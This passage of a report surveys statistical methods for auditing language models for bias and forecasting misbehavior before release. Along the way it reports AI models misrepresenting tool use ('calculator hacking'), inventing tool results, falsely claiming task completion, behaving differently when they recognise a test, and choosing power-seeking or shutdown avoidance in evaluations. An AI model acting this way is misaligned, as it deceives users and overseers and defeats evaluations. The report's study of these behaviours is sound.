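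Language seemed to matter little when refusal rates were averaged across models. For each type of request, the eight languages' averages were within 5 percentage points of one another. But within individual models, the differences between languages were much larger than chance would produce. Each model's ranking of the languages by refusal rate had little in common with any other model's, so most of these differences canceled out in the average.

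Martorell and colleagues measure a bias between two versions of a request by the direction of disagreement:

direction = (b − c) / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that a model refuses only in the changed version, and c is the number it refuses only in the original. Suppose one model has b = 30 and c = 10, and another has b = 10 and c = 30. Their directions are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero although both models are clearly biased.

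Averaging the absolute values gives 0.5, but an unbiased model would also score above zero, because its changes, like coin tosses, would rarely split exactly in half. With 40 changes, chance alone gives 0.125 on average. Martorell and colleagues subtract this amount, leaving 0.375 here. By this measure, the models had significant biases between the US and Chinese sides on requests about power but not on the control requests. For the eight languages, the researchers compared the gap between a model's most and least refused languages with the gap after randomly shuffling its verdicts.

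Someone who relies on one model gains nothing from an opposite bias in another. Opposite biases cancel across society only if people use the models about equally. When the researchers weighted each model by its traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the models refused attempts to take someone's power significantly more often in Hindi and French than in English. This was largely due to one model that carried 40% of the weight.

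PowerBench was far too small to detect an effect of a fraction of a percentage point in any one model. With 192 pairs, 10% of them discordant, the minimum detectable effect is about 6.4 points. Pooling the three types of power request lowers it only to 3.7 points.

### Edits that change too much

If an edit changes more than the suspected feature, an auditor will be wrong to attribute the whole difference in outputs to that feature, however many pairs there are. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1% to 3%. But besides names and pronouns, the versions also differed in how they described the applicant, with words such as "decisive" in the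 male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones.

To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and paired each set of descriptions with both male and female names, titles and pronouns. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, the names, titles and pronouns explained 59% of the gap for DeepSeek and about a third for Llama and Mistral. For GPT-4o mini, they had no significant effect, and the estimate slightly favored women. The descriptions accounted for the rest of the gap. The smaller experiment was also less precise. For GPT-4o mini, the smallest gap it could detect was about 0.6% of salary, compared with about 0.2% in the full comparison.

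Even when auditors change only a name, they change more than the trait they are testing, since a name also hints at education, income and citizenship. PowerBench has a similar problem with nationality, because its China-aligned countries are poorer and more often under sanctions than its US-aligned ones. Auditors can guard against some of these errors by including a change that should have no effect. Martorell and colleagues swapped pairs of neutral countries and, as expected, found no bias beyond chance.

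### Artificial prompts

Gao and colleagues' models saw only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, and they answered in one word without reasoning first. An employer's software would probably supply a full job description and ask for more than one word. Such details can matter greatly. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. A trivial change of wording can also remove a bias. In OpenAI's "ece" example, replacing "5" with "some" made the mix of answers the same for Ashley and Anthony.

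Swapping names can miss some biases even when the prompts are real. Eloundou and colleagues used real requests but replayed the same words under every name, whereas groups differ in what they ask about and how they write. If a model gives worse answers to a writing style that is more common in one group, swapping names will not reveal it.

### Testing one version and releasing another

An audit should test the version of the model that people will use. If OpenAI had tested its models only before reinforcement learning, it would have overstated their stereotype rates several times over. The way the model receives a name also affects these rates. For GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves.

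Developers may also compress a model after testing it. One method, quantization, stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten open models with up to 14 billion weights in five ways each and compared the 50 compressed models with the originals on 13 bias datasets. On one dataset of multi-turn conversations, 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score did not change significantly. On two others, 13% to 14% flipped. The researchers turned off random word choice, so it cannot explain the flips.

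Flips in opposite directions cancel in the overall score but may not cancel within each group of people. Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10%, while those about men rose by 7%. Hua and colleagues report differences of up to 33 points between groups within the same model, but the two extremes they compare come from different models.

After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of overall scores had also shifted significantly, with no general tendency toward more or less bias. Compression to 8 bits changed about 2% of scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Answers were most likely to flip when the original model had been close to evenly split between options. Some flip rates are upper limits, because about half of the changes the automated grader reported on two datasets were false. The tested models are also small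 compared with the leading commercial ones, which may react differently.

A stable overall score is weak evidence that a small bias stayed the same. If compression flips 21% of responses, a comparison on 2,000 questions can reliably detect only net changes of about 2.9 points or more, and detecting a half-point change takes about 66,000. Auditing the compressed model directly can take far fewer prompts. The earlier example of a half-point bias needed 15,700 pairs.

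## Screening a model for many possible biases

The audits described so far each tested for a bias that someone already suspected. To find others, a developer can list hundreds of features that might affect a model's decisions and test every one. But a longer list will produce more false alarms by chance.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 features of loan applications, from the applicant's first name to the number of exclamation marks, and 10 of them change the model's decisions. If each test has 80% power and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, the developer will find about 8 of the 10 real biases. About 5% of the other 990 features, or 50, will also give significant results by chance, so roughly six in seven findings will be false.

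### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.005% instead of 5%. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm, at or below 5%. Without it, 100 independent tests of an unbiased model would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time.

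A developer who can live with a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported as real. The developer ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with (k/m) × q, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The procedure reports every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. These are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests, with q at 5%:

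| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | yes |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0% | yes |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.5% | no |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2.0% | yes |
| 5 | 4.1% | 2.5% | no |

The other five p-values range from 13% to 88%, far above their limits. The last p-value within its limit is at rank 4, so a developer using this procedure would report the first four results, including the one at rank 3. The developer would report two with the Bonferroni correction and five with no correction.

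When real biases are rare, the two methods give similar results, because the limit at rank k is only k times the Bonferroni threshold. In the example with 1,000 features, either method would find only about one of the 10 real biases unless the developer enlarged the sample.

The necessary sample grows much more slowly than the number of tests. In the sample-size formula, the correction changes only the 1.96, which becomes 3.48 for 100 tests and 4.06 for 1,000. Since (3.48 + 0.84)² is about 2.4 times (1.96 + 0.84)², correcting for 100 tests multiplies the sample by 2.4. The factor is 3.1 for 1,000 tests and 3.7 for 10,000. Detecting a half-point bias with 5% discordant pairs then takes about 37,000 pairs per feature for 100 tests and 48,000 for 1,000, instead of 15,700. Most of the expense comes from the number of features tested. At a tenth of a cent per decision and two decisions per pair,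 testing 1,000 features with 48,000 pairs each would cost about $96,000.

### Why borderline findings are exaggerated

A strict threshold also tends to exaggerate the biases that pass it. Suppose a developer tests 100 features with 2,500 pairs each, and 5% of the pairs are discordant. The standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so a measured bias must reach 1.56 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold. A true bias of one point will pass about 11% of the time, and when it does, the estimate will average 1.8 points. A true bias of half a point will pass only 1% of the time, with an average estimate more than three times its true size.

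*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* shows the effect in real data. The study compared brain recordings from people with and without psychiatric diagnoses, using small samples drawn from a larger dataset. With samples of 30, power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant effects were more than five times as large as in the full dataset. The study measured effects by the share of variance they explain, which is a squared quantity, so a fivefold exaggeration means the difference between groups was exaggerated a little over twofold.

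The developer can remove the exaggeration by testing the selected features again on new pairs and reporting only the new estimates, because chance is as likely to lower those estimates as to raise them.

Retesting also reduces the number of pairs needed. In the example with 1,000 features, the developer could run the first round at the uncorrected 5% threshold, with 15,700 pairs per feature, and get about 58 findings. The second round has to correct for only 58 tests. With about 49,000 new pairs per finding, it would confirm 95% of the real half-point biases that reached it. Together, the two rounds use about 18.5 million pairs and find 7.6 of the 10 real biases on average, while a single strict round uses 48 million pairs to find 8.

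### An automated screen

Arcuschin and colleagues built a screen that generates its own list of features and looks for any that change a model's decisions without appearing as a justification in its written reasoning.

For each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the researchers sorted the applications into 10 groups of similar cases and gave a language model three from each group. The model proposed features that might sway a biased evaluator. It was not given the tested models' answers, so its proposals could not be based on chance patterns in them. Across the three tasks, it proposed 647 features, including 91 duplicates.

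A second language model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. A third model checked whether the versions differed in any other way that might matter, and removed 235 of the remaining 556 candidates. It rejected résumé length, for example, because the shorter résumés had also lost accomplishments. Adding or removing "(he/him)" after a name passed easily.

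The tested models decided on both versions of each application, and the researchers applied McNemar's test to the pairs where the two decisions differed. They used a separate Bonferroni correction for each model and task, so the significance threshold for a single feature was between 0.03% and 0.16%.

To save money, they tested in stages, starting with about 200 pairs per feature and doubling the number each time. Repeated testing creates another source of false alarms, since every look at the data gives chance another opportunity. An analyst who applies the 5% threshold after each of five equal batches will get a false alarm about 14% of the time. The researchers therefore used an O'Brien–Fleming rule, which comes from clinical trials and sets a very strict threshold at first:

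threshold at a stage = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the fraction of the available applications used so far, z is the number of standard errors required at the end, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 features, z is 3.48. To count as significant, a bias must reach 6.96 standard errors after a quarter of the data, or 4.92 after half. Results that strong occur by chance so rarely that the early looks add almost nothing to the false-alarm rate.

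The researchers also stopped testing a feature when they estimated by simulation that it had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. The only error this can cause is missing a real bias. Together, the two stopping rules cut costs by about a third.

Other sequential methods don't need a schedule. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, calculate at each step the probability that an ordinary test will reach significance at its planned sample size, and stop once that probability is high enough. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test for changes in a model's behavior. The test can run indefinitely while keeping its overall false-alarm rate within a set limit, and under certain technical conditions it will eventually detect any change of the kind it targets.

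In the last step of Arcuschin and colleagues' screen, a grader read the models' reasoning. The researchers dropped a feature for a given model if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses or in more than 30% of discordant pairs. This suits their purpose, since someone who reads the reasoning could find such a bias without a statistical test. But it removes some of the largest effects. In hiring, an address in the employer's city rather than in a distant country raised the pass rate by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18, but both were dropped because the models mentioned them. A developer estimating total harm should keep such features on the list, because a bias changes just as many decisions whether or not the model's reasoning mentions it.

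The filter also makes models harder to compare. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in university admissions, but it had cited 87% of the candidate features in its ordinary reasoning, so the researchers did not test those features on it.

### What the screen found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, made by five developers, and reported 52 biases with a median size of 3.1 percentage points. The project cost about $5,000 in model calls, or $97 per reported bias.

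Many of the 52 findings overlap. The list of features contained several versions of gender, for instance, and four of the findings are for gender bias in Claude Sonnet 4 on hiring. Counting each type of bias once per model and task leaves about 30.

Each of the 21 screens, one for each model and task, had at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms across all of them is about one at most.

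The reported confidence intervals seem to contradict this. Only 35 of the 52 (67%) exclude zero, although every bias passed a test far stricter than the 5% threshold that corresponds to a 95% interval. For example, the paper reports a bias of 1.7 points in favor of women in GPT-4.1's loan decisions, with an interval from −0.9 to +4.2.

This is because the intervals ignore the pairing. The researchers used a method from *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000), which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before calculating the interval. Chen (2026) notes in *Agresti-Caffo confidence interval for the difference of two independent proportions* that the method is for independent groups, so its intervals include the noise that pairing removes.

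The paper's intervals are too wide, so they understate the evidence that these biases exist. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority applicants in the loan task, the paper reports a bias of 6.0 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 9.3. McNemar's test on the same 1,490 pairs gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion, which corresponds to a bias of 7.3 standard errors. The standard error is therefore about 0.8 points, and the paired interval runs from 4.4 to 7.6, half as wide as the published one. For the GPT-4.1 result, even the loosest threshold in the study implies a paired interval that starts at about 0.6 points or higher.

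Arcuschin and colleagues say their estimates should be read as lower bounds, because the strict thresholds suppress borderline results. That is a good reason to think there are more than 52 biases, but the same thresholds exaggerate the size of those that barely pass. Stopping a test early adds to the exaggeration, because a test is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. The exaggeration is negligible for a result like Claude's 6.0 points, which would have passed almost any threshold. It could be considerable for the biases of 1.5 to 2 points, which the study did not remeasure on fresh applications.

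### Biases too small for the screen

The paper includes a table of minimum detectable effects, which assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant. At a threshold of 0.1%, which is typical after correction, the minimum is 4.6 points with 1,600 pairs and 6.5 points with 800. The median finding, 3.1 points, is smaller than both. This is possible because the observed share of discordant pairs ranged from 5% to 20%, and at 5% the minimum is half as large, or 2.3 points with 1,600 pairs.

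Even in the best case, with 2,500 pairs and 5% of them discordant, the smallest bias the screen can reliably detect is about 1.9 percentage points after correcting for 100 features. The screen will therefore miss most biases of around one point and nearly all smaller ones. To detect a half-point bias reliably, it would need about 15 times as many applications as the largest of the three datasets contains.

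A check by Arcuschin and colleagues shows that failing to detect a bias is weak evidence that a model doesn't have it. They retested nine hiring features on Gemma 3 12B with all 1,336 applications and three new sets of edits. Their main study had flagged four of these features, though in other models, and had not flagged the other five. The average shift was 1.6 points for the flagged features and 2.0 points for the others.

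Repeating the whole screen also gave somewhat different lists of biases. In five runs of the loan task on the same model, the screen found a gender bias every time, biases for formal tone and good English four times, and a bias toward ethnic minorities only twice.

The researchers also planted biases to see whether the screen would find them. It caught 34 of 40 that the model had instructions to hide, and the six misses all came from the grader that checked the reasoning. But the model was told to always approve one type of applicant and always reject the other, so these results are little evidence of whether the screen would find a bias of half a point.

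### Biases that nobody lists

The screen can test only features that a person or a model has generated. A list based on 30 loan applications may well include religion and writing style, but nobody would have thought to add goblins, which OpenAI's models mentioned unusually often.

One way to screen for biases is to start from the model's outputs. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after a modification. A language model read 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and proposed a difference between the two versions. Another model then scored responses to new prompts by how well they fit the proposed difference, without being told which version wrote them. The researchers tested whether the scores separated the two versions, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure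 to control the false discovery rate at 5%.

An average of 108 out of 135 hypotheses passed for a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning. None of the 135 passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, so the method does not confirm everything the first model proposes. However, whether a side effect appears depends on the prompts. On a different set, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed for the Harry Potter model, which left more answers incomplete and made more factual errors.

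After the researchers edited ten facts in one model, it began to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, probably because some of the edits concerned places such as Tirana. This was the strangest result, and hardly anyone would have listed it in advance as a suspected bias.

This method works for fairly large differences. In the weakest findings, the scores distinguished a response by one version from a response by the other about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a feature that is simply present or absent, that means it appears about 14 percentage points more often in one version's responses. A shift of half a percentage point would rarely be visible in the 20 pairs the first model uses to form its hypothesis.

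A developer can also let an AI agent choose each new test based on earlier results. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents open questions, such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When agents relied on their own judgment instead of statistical tests, the false discovery rate averaged between about 40% and 95%, depending on the search method. Asking the tested model to describe its own behavior was among the worst methods.

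The researchers brought the rate down to about 10% with e-values, which work like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model lacks a certain behavior. If the model does lack it, the winnings do not grow on average, so a large sum is evidence that the model has the behavior. Winnings from successive batches multiply, so an agent can keep testing a promising idea without the false alarms that repeated looks at p-values would cause.

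A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects the findings. With 20 hypotheses and a 10% limit on false discoveries, a single finding needs winnings of at least $200, while four findings need at least $50 each. Unlike the original procedure, this version guarantees the limit however the hypotheses are related, even if several describe nearly the same behavior.

Adding this step to the agents' searches eliminated 36% of the true discoveries on average. Part of the loss occurred because the maximum number of hypotheses had to be set in advance. An agent that plans for 40 and tests only 20 faces a threshold twice as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, adjusts to the number actually tested, but it limits how long the agent can pursue each hypothesis and, in its standard form, hides the tested model's answers from the part of the system that chooses what to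 test next. DISCO confirmed about seven behaviors per run, compared with about four for a similar method with a fixed maximum.

These behaviors were also large. When a behavior normally occurs half the time, a check with 100 queries can reliably confirm only shifts of about 12 percentage points or more. The statistical method would work for smaller shifts, but each hypothesis would need thousands of queries.

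### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Arcuschin and colleagues accepted missing some biases to avoid false alarms, because they considered the credibility of the reported biases more important than catching every one. That makes sense for a paper that publicly attributes racial and gender biases to commercial models. They acknowledge that other users might choose a different balance.

When a developer screens its own model before release, however, a false alarm in the first round only leads to one more test. At a tenth of a cent per decision, the second round described earlier costs about $100 per finding. Most of the 58 findings are false, but the follow-up still costs only about $750 for each real bias it confirms. A missed half-point bias changes 50,000 outcomes in 10 million decisions, so even a small harm per decision justifies the expense.

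False alarms do harm when someone acts on them without a second test. If a developer retrains a model to remove a bias that never existed, the retraining may create a real one in the opposite direction. A false alarm could also delay a useful product or lead a regulator to accuse a company wrongly. The developer should therefore keep the first threshold loose and apply the strict correction to the fresh sample, before anyone changes the model or publishes the result.

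## Predicting deployment behavior before release

Audits and screens show how a model behaves on prompts that a developer chose. Before release, the developer also needs to know how often the model will misbehave on users' prompts, which are more varied and far more numerous. The developer can predict this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test, or by replaying real conversations with the new model and counting the failures.

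### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Because a model chooses its words partly at random, a prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may get a harmful one the next time someone sends it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with partly random word choice, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

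*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) bases its forecasts on how much risk varies among queries that appear safe. For each query, the researchers measured the elicitation probability, the probability that a single answer shows the behavior in question. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in an ordinary test, but it is much closer to failure than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

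Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment contains more extreme ones. A set of 100,000 queries contains about one from the riskiest 0.001%, which a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss. Jones and colleagues estimate how risky that query is from the trend among the riskiest queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

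score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to shares too small to appear in the test.

In a hypothetical example, the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Narrowing the group tenfold reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line rule, each further tenfold narrowing reduces it by another third, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest query among 10,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest among 100,000 about 1.7%.

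Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the probability that the behavior occurs at least once when the model answers every query one time:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

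Suppose each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behavior frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

Aggregate risk is useful for behaviors where a single occurrence would be a disaster, but less useful for harms that add up. Over 500 million conversations, aggregate risk is practically 100% whether the model fails in 1 of 100,000 conversations or 1 in a million, even though the first rate produces ten times as many failures. The expected number of failures is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, but Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts of this number.

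### How accurate the extrapolation is

For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict how Anthropic models from 2024 would respond to between 10,000 and 500,000 queries. In a second set of experiments, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives an assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

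The table gives their average logarithmic errors as factors. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten.

| Behavior | Quantity | Typical error, extrapolation | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Dangerous information | Behavior frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
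| Dangerous information | Aggregate risk | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-query risk | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices | Behavior frequency | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

A few very large misses account for much of the 47-fold average error, since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. With 1,000 test queries, the typical error fell to about 22-fold. The worst-query forecasts for misaligned choices look much better partly because the probabilities were already high and cannot exceed 100%.

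Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is. Extrapolation underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the forecasts about dangerous information, while the simpler method did so in 72%. For misaligned choices, extrapolation underestimated the risk in 24% of the forecasts.

Most of the tests on dangerous information measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. But a model can convey the same facts in many ways, and estimating the probability of any harmful answer by sampling from the model can take tens of thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues needed far fewer. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the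 altered model gives harmful answers a tenth of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. About 50 of every 500 answers from the altered model would be harmful, which is enough for a fair estimate. The method requires access to the model's weights.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool, but real users may phrase their requests differently from the test queries. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

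Angell and colleagues also report accurate worst-case forecasts for queries outside the test set. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a part they measured and a part they forecast. Both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, and the second was only a little over twice as large as the first. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most about a thousandfold. They did not test whether the straight line holds for a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones.

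### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use has a large sample of realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT conversations to predict how OpenAI's next models would behave. They sampled user messages at random, removed personal details, and kept each conversation up to the sampled message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply.

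A GPT-5 grader checked the replies for 20 types of misbehavior. Eleven concerned disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or advice on self-harm, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The share of replies flagged for each type was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the rates.

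The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts and the API, which other companies use to build ChatGPT's models into their own software. The results therefore do not cover most of the hiring and lending tools where a small bias could affect many decisions.

For nine types of disallowed content, the researchers compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Replay's one error was predicting that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content, when the rate actually rose by about two thirds. For smaller changes, replay was right in 8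 of 14 cases, which is close to chance.

The forecasts also came fairly close to the real rates. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold.

A high correlation between forecast and real rates is easy to achieve, because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

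Williams and colleagues had preregistered a stricter test of whether replay would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change, and replay failed it. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected for having changed, and a developer can't identify those categories until after release.

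The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Over 100 million replies, a developer would have expected 1,700 cases and got 35,200. Replay also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, when the rate actually rose.

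Replay did better at discovering this behavior. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. The researchers knew of no other important new misbehavior in the period, so this is one success in one attempt, on a fairly common behavior.

### Why replay misses

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference beyond chance between replayed and real behavior had to come from the replay setup. The setup was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The replay software differed from the software that serves users, and tools such as web search depend on outside conditions that are hard to recreate.

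The rest of the error comes from changes in what people ask. A more capable model or a new tool attracts requests that old conversations do not contain. Using the most recent conversations may help. Rates also drift while a model is in use, partly because OpenAI updates its system prompts. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, so a forecast's accuracy can change from week to week.

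Agents are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. A detector that had to choose between a real and a simulated continuation then mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

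Even a perfect replay would miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the detection limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur about 12,500 times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the unequal sampling. Another approach estimates the rate of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce mildly excessive replies, 10% of those produce worse ones, and 10% of those produce extreme ones, then 0.1% of prompts produce extreme replies, and each stage is common enough to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to estimate how often models write extremely long replies, with as few as 200 test prompts. However, they used an algorithm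 to assemble the prompts from word fragments, and they warn that the resulting rates are not estimates of real-world frequency.

### Models that recognize a test

Realistic conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer before release than it is in use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% later.

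Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own behavior came from a test. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They also found that the reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before it answers mentioned being tested in about 27% of runs on tests for scheming, but in fewer than 0.02% of real or replayed conversations.

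Bias audits could have the same problem. Sparse prompts that require a "yes" or "no", like those of Gao and colleagues, look like tests, and a model might treat two versions of the same applicant alike in such a test but differently inside an employer's software. Replaying real requests under different names, as Eloundou and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

A model can still look better in replay than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the grader relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to the grader missing more failures.

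### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of 19 misbehaviors in these replies with the rates in real use. By the rule of three, a sample of this size can detect misbehaviors that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies.

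The forecasts were off by roughly threefold on average, and 95% were off by no more than about elevenfold. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to learn which failures are common and which are rare, but not to confirm a company's claim of a modest improvement.

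WildChat was a much less accurate predictor of the six misbehaviors most closely connected to agents, such as falsely reporting that a task is complete. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they rarely resemble long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six agentic categories than for the others. They also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include the six agentic ones. Both figures can be correct only if they were calculated differently.

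### Can replay detect a small shift?

Both methods predict how often a recognizable failure will occur, where a twofold or threefold error is tolerable. A developer who expects 5,000 dangerous answers and gets 15,000 at least knew that the number would not be 50 or 5 million. The same error makes a forecast useless for a small shift, because a forecast that is off by even a tenth cannot distinguish the screening model's pass rates of 49.5% and 50.0%.

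Extrapolation does not fit this problem because it uses only the ten most extreme queries in a test, while a small shift is spread over many ordinary queries.

Replay is more promising if the developer compares two models instead of forecasting a rate. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that flaws in the replay setup would affect both results. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for multiple tests, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

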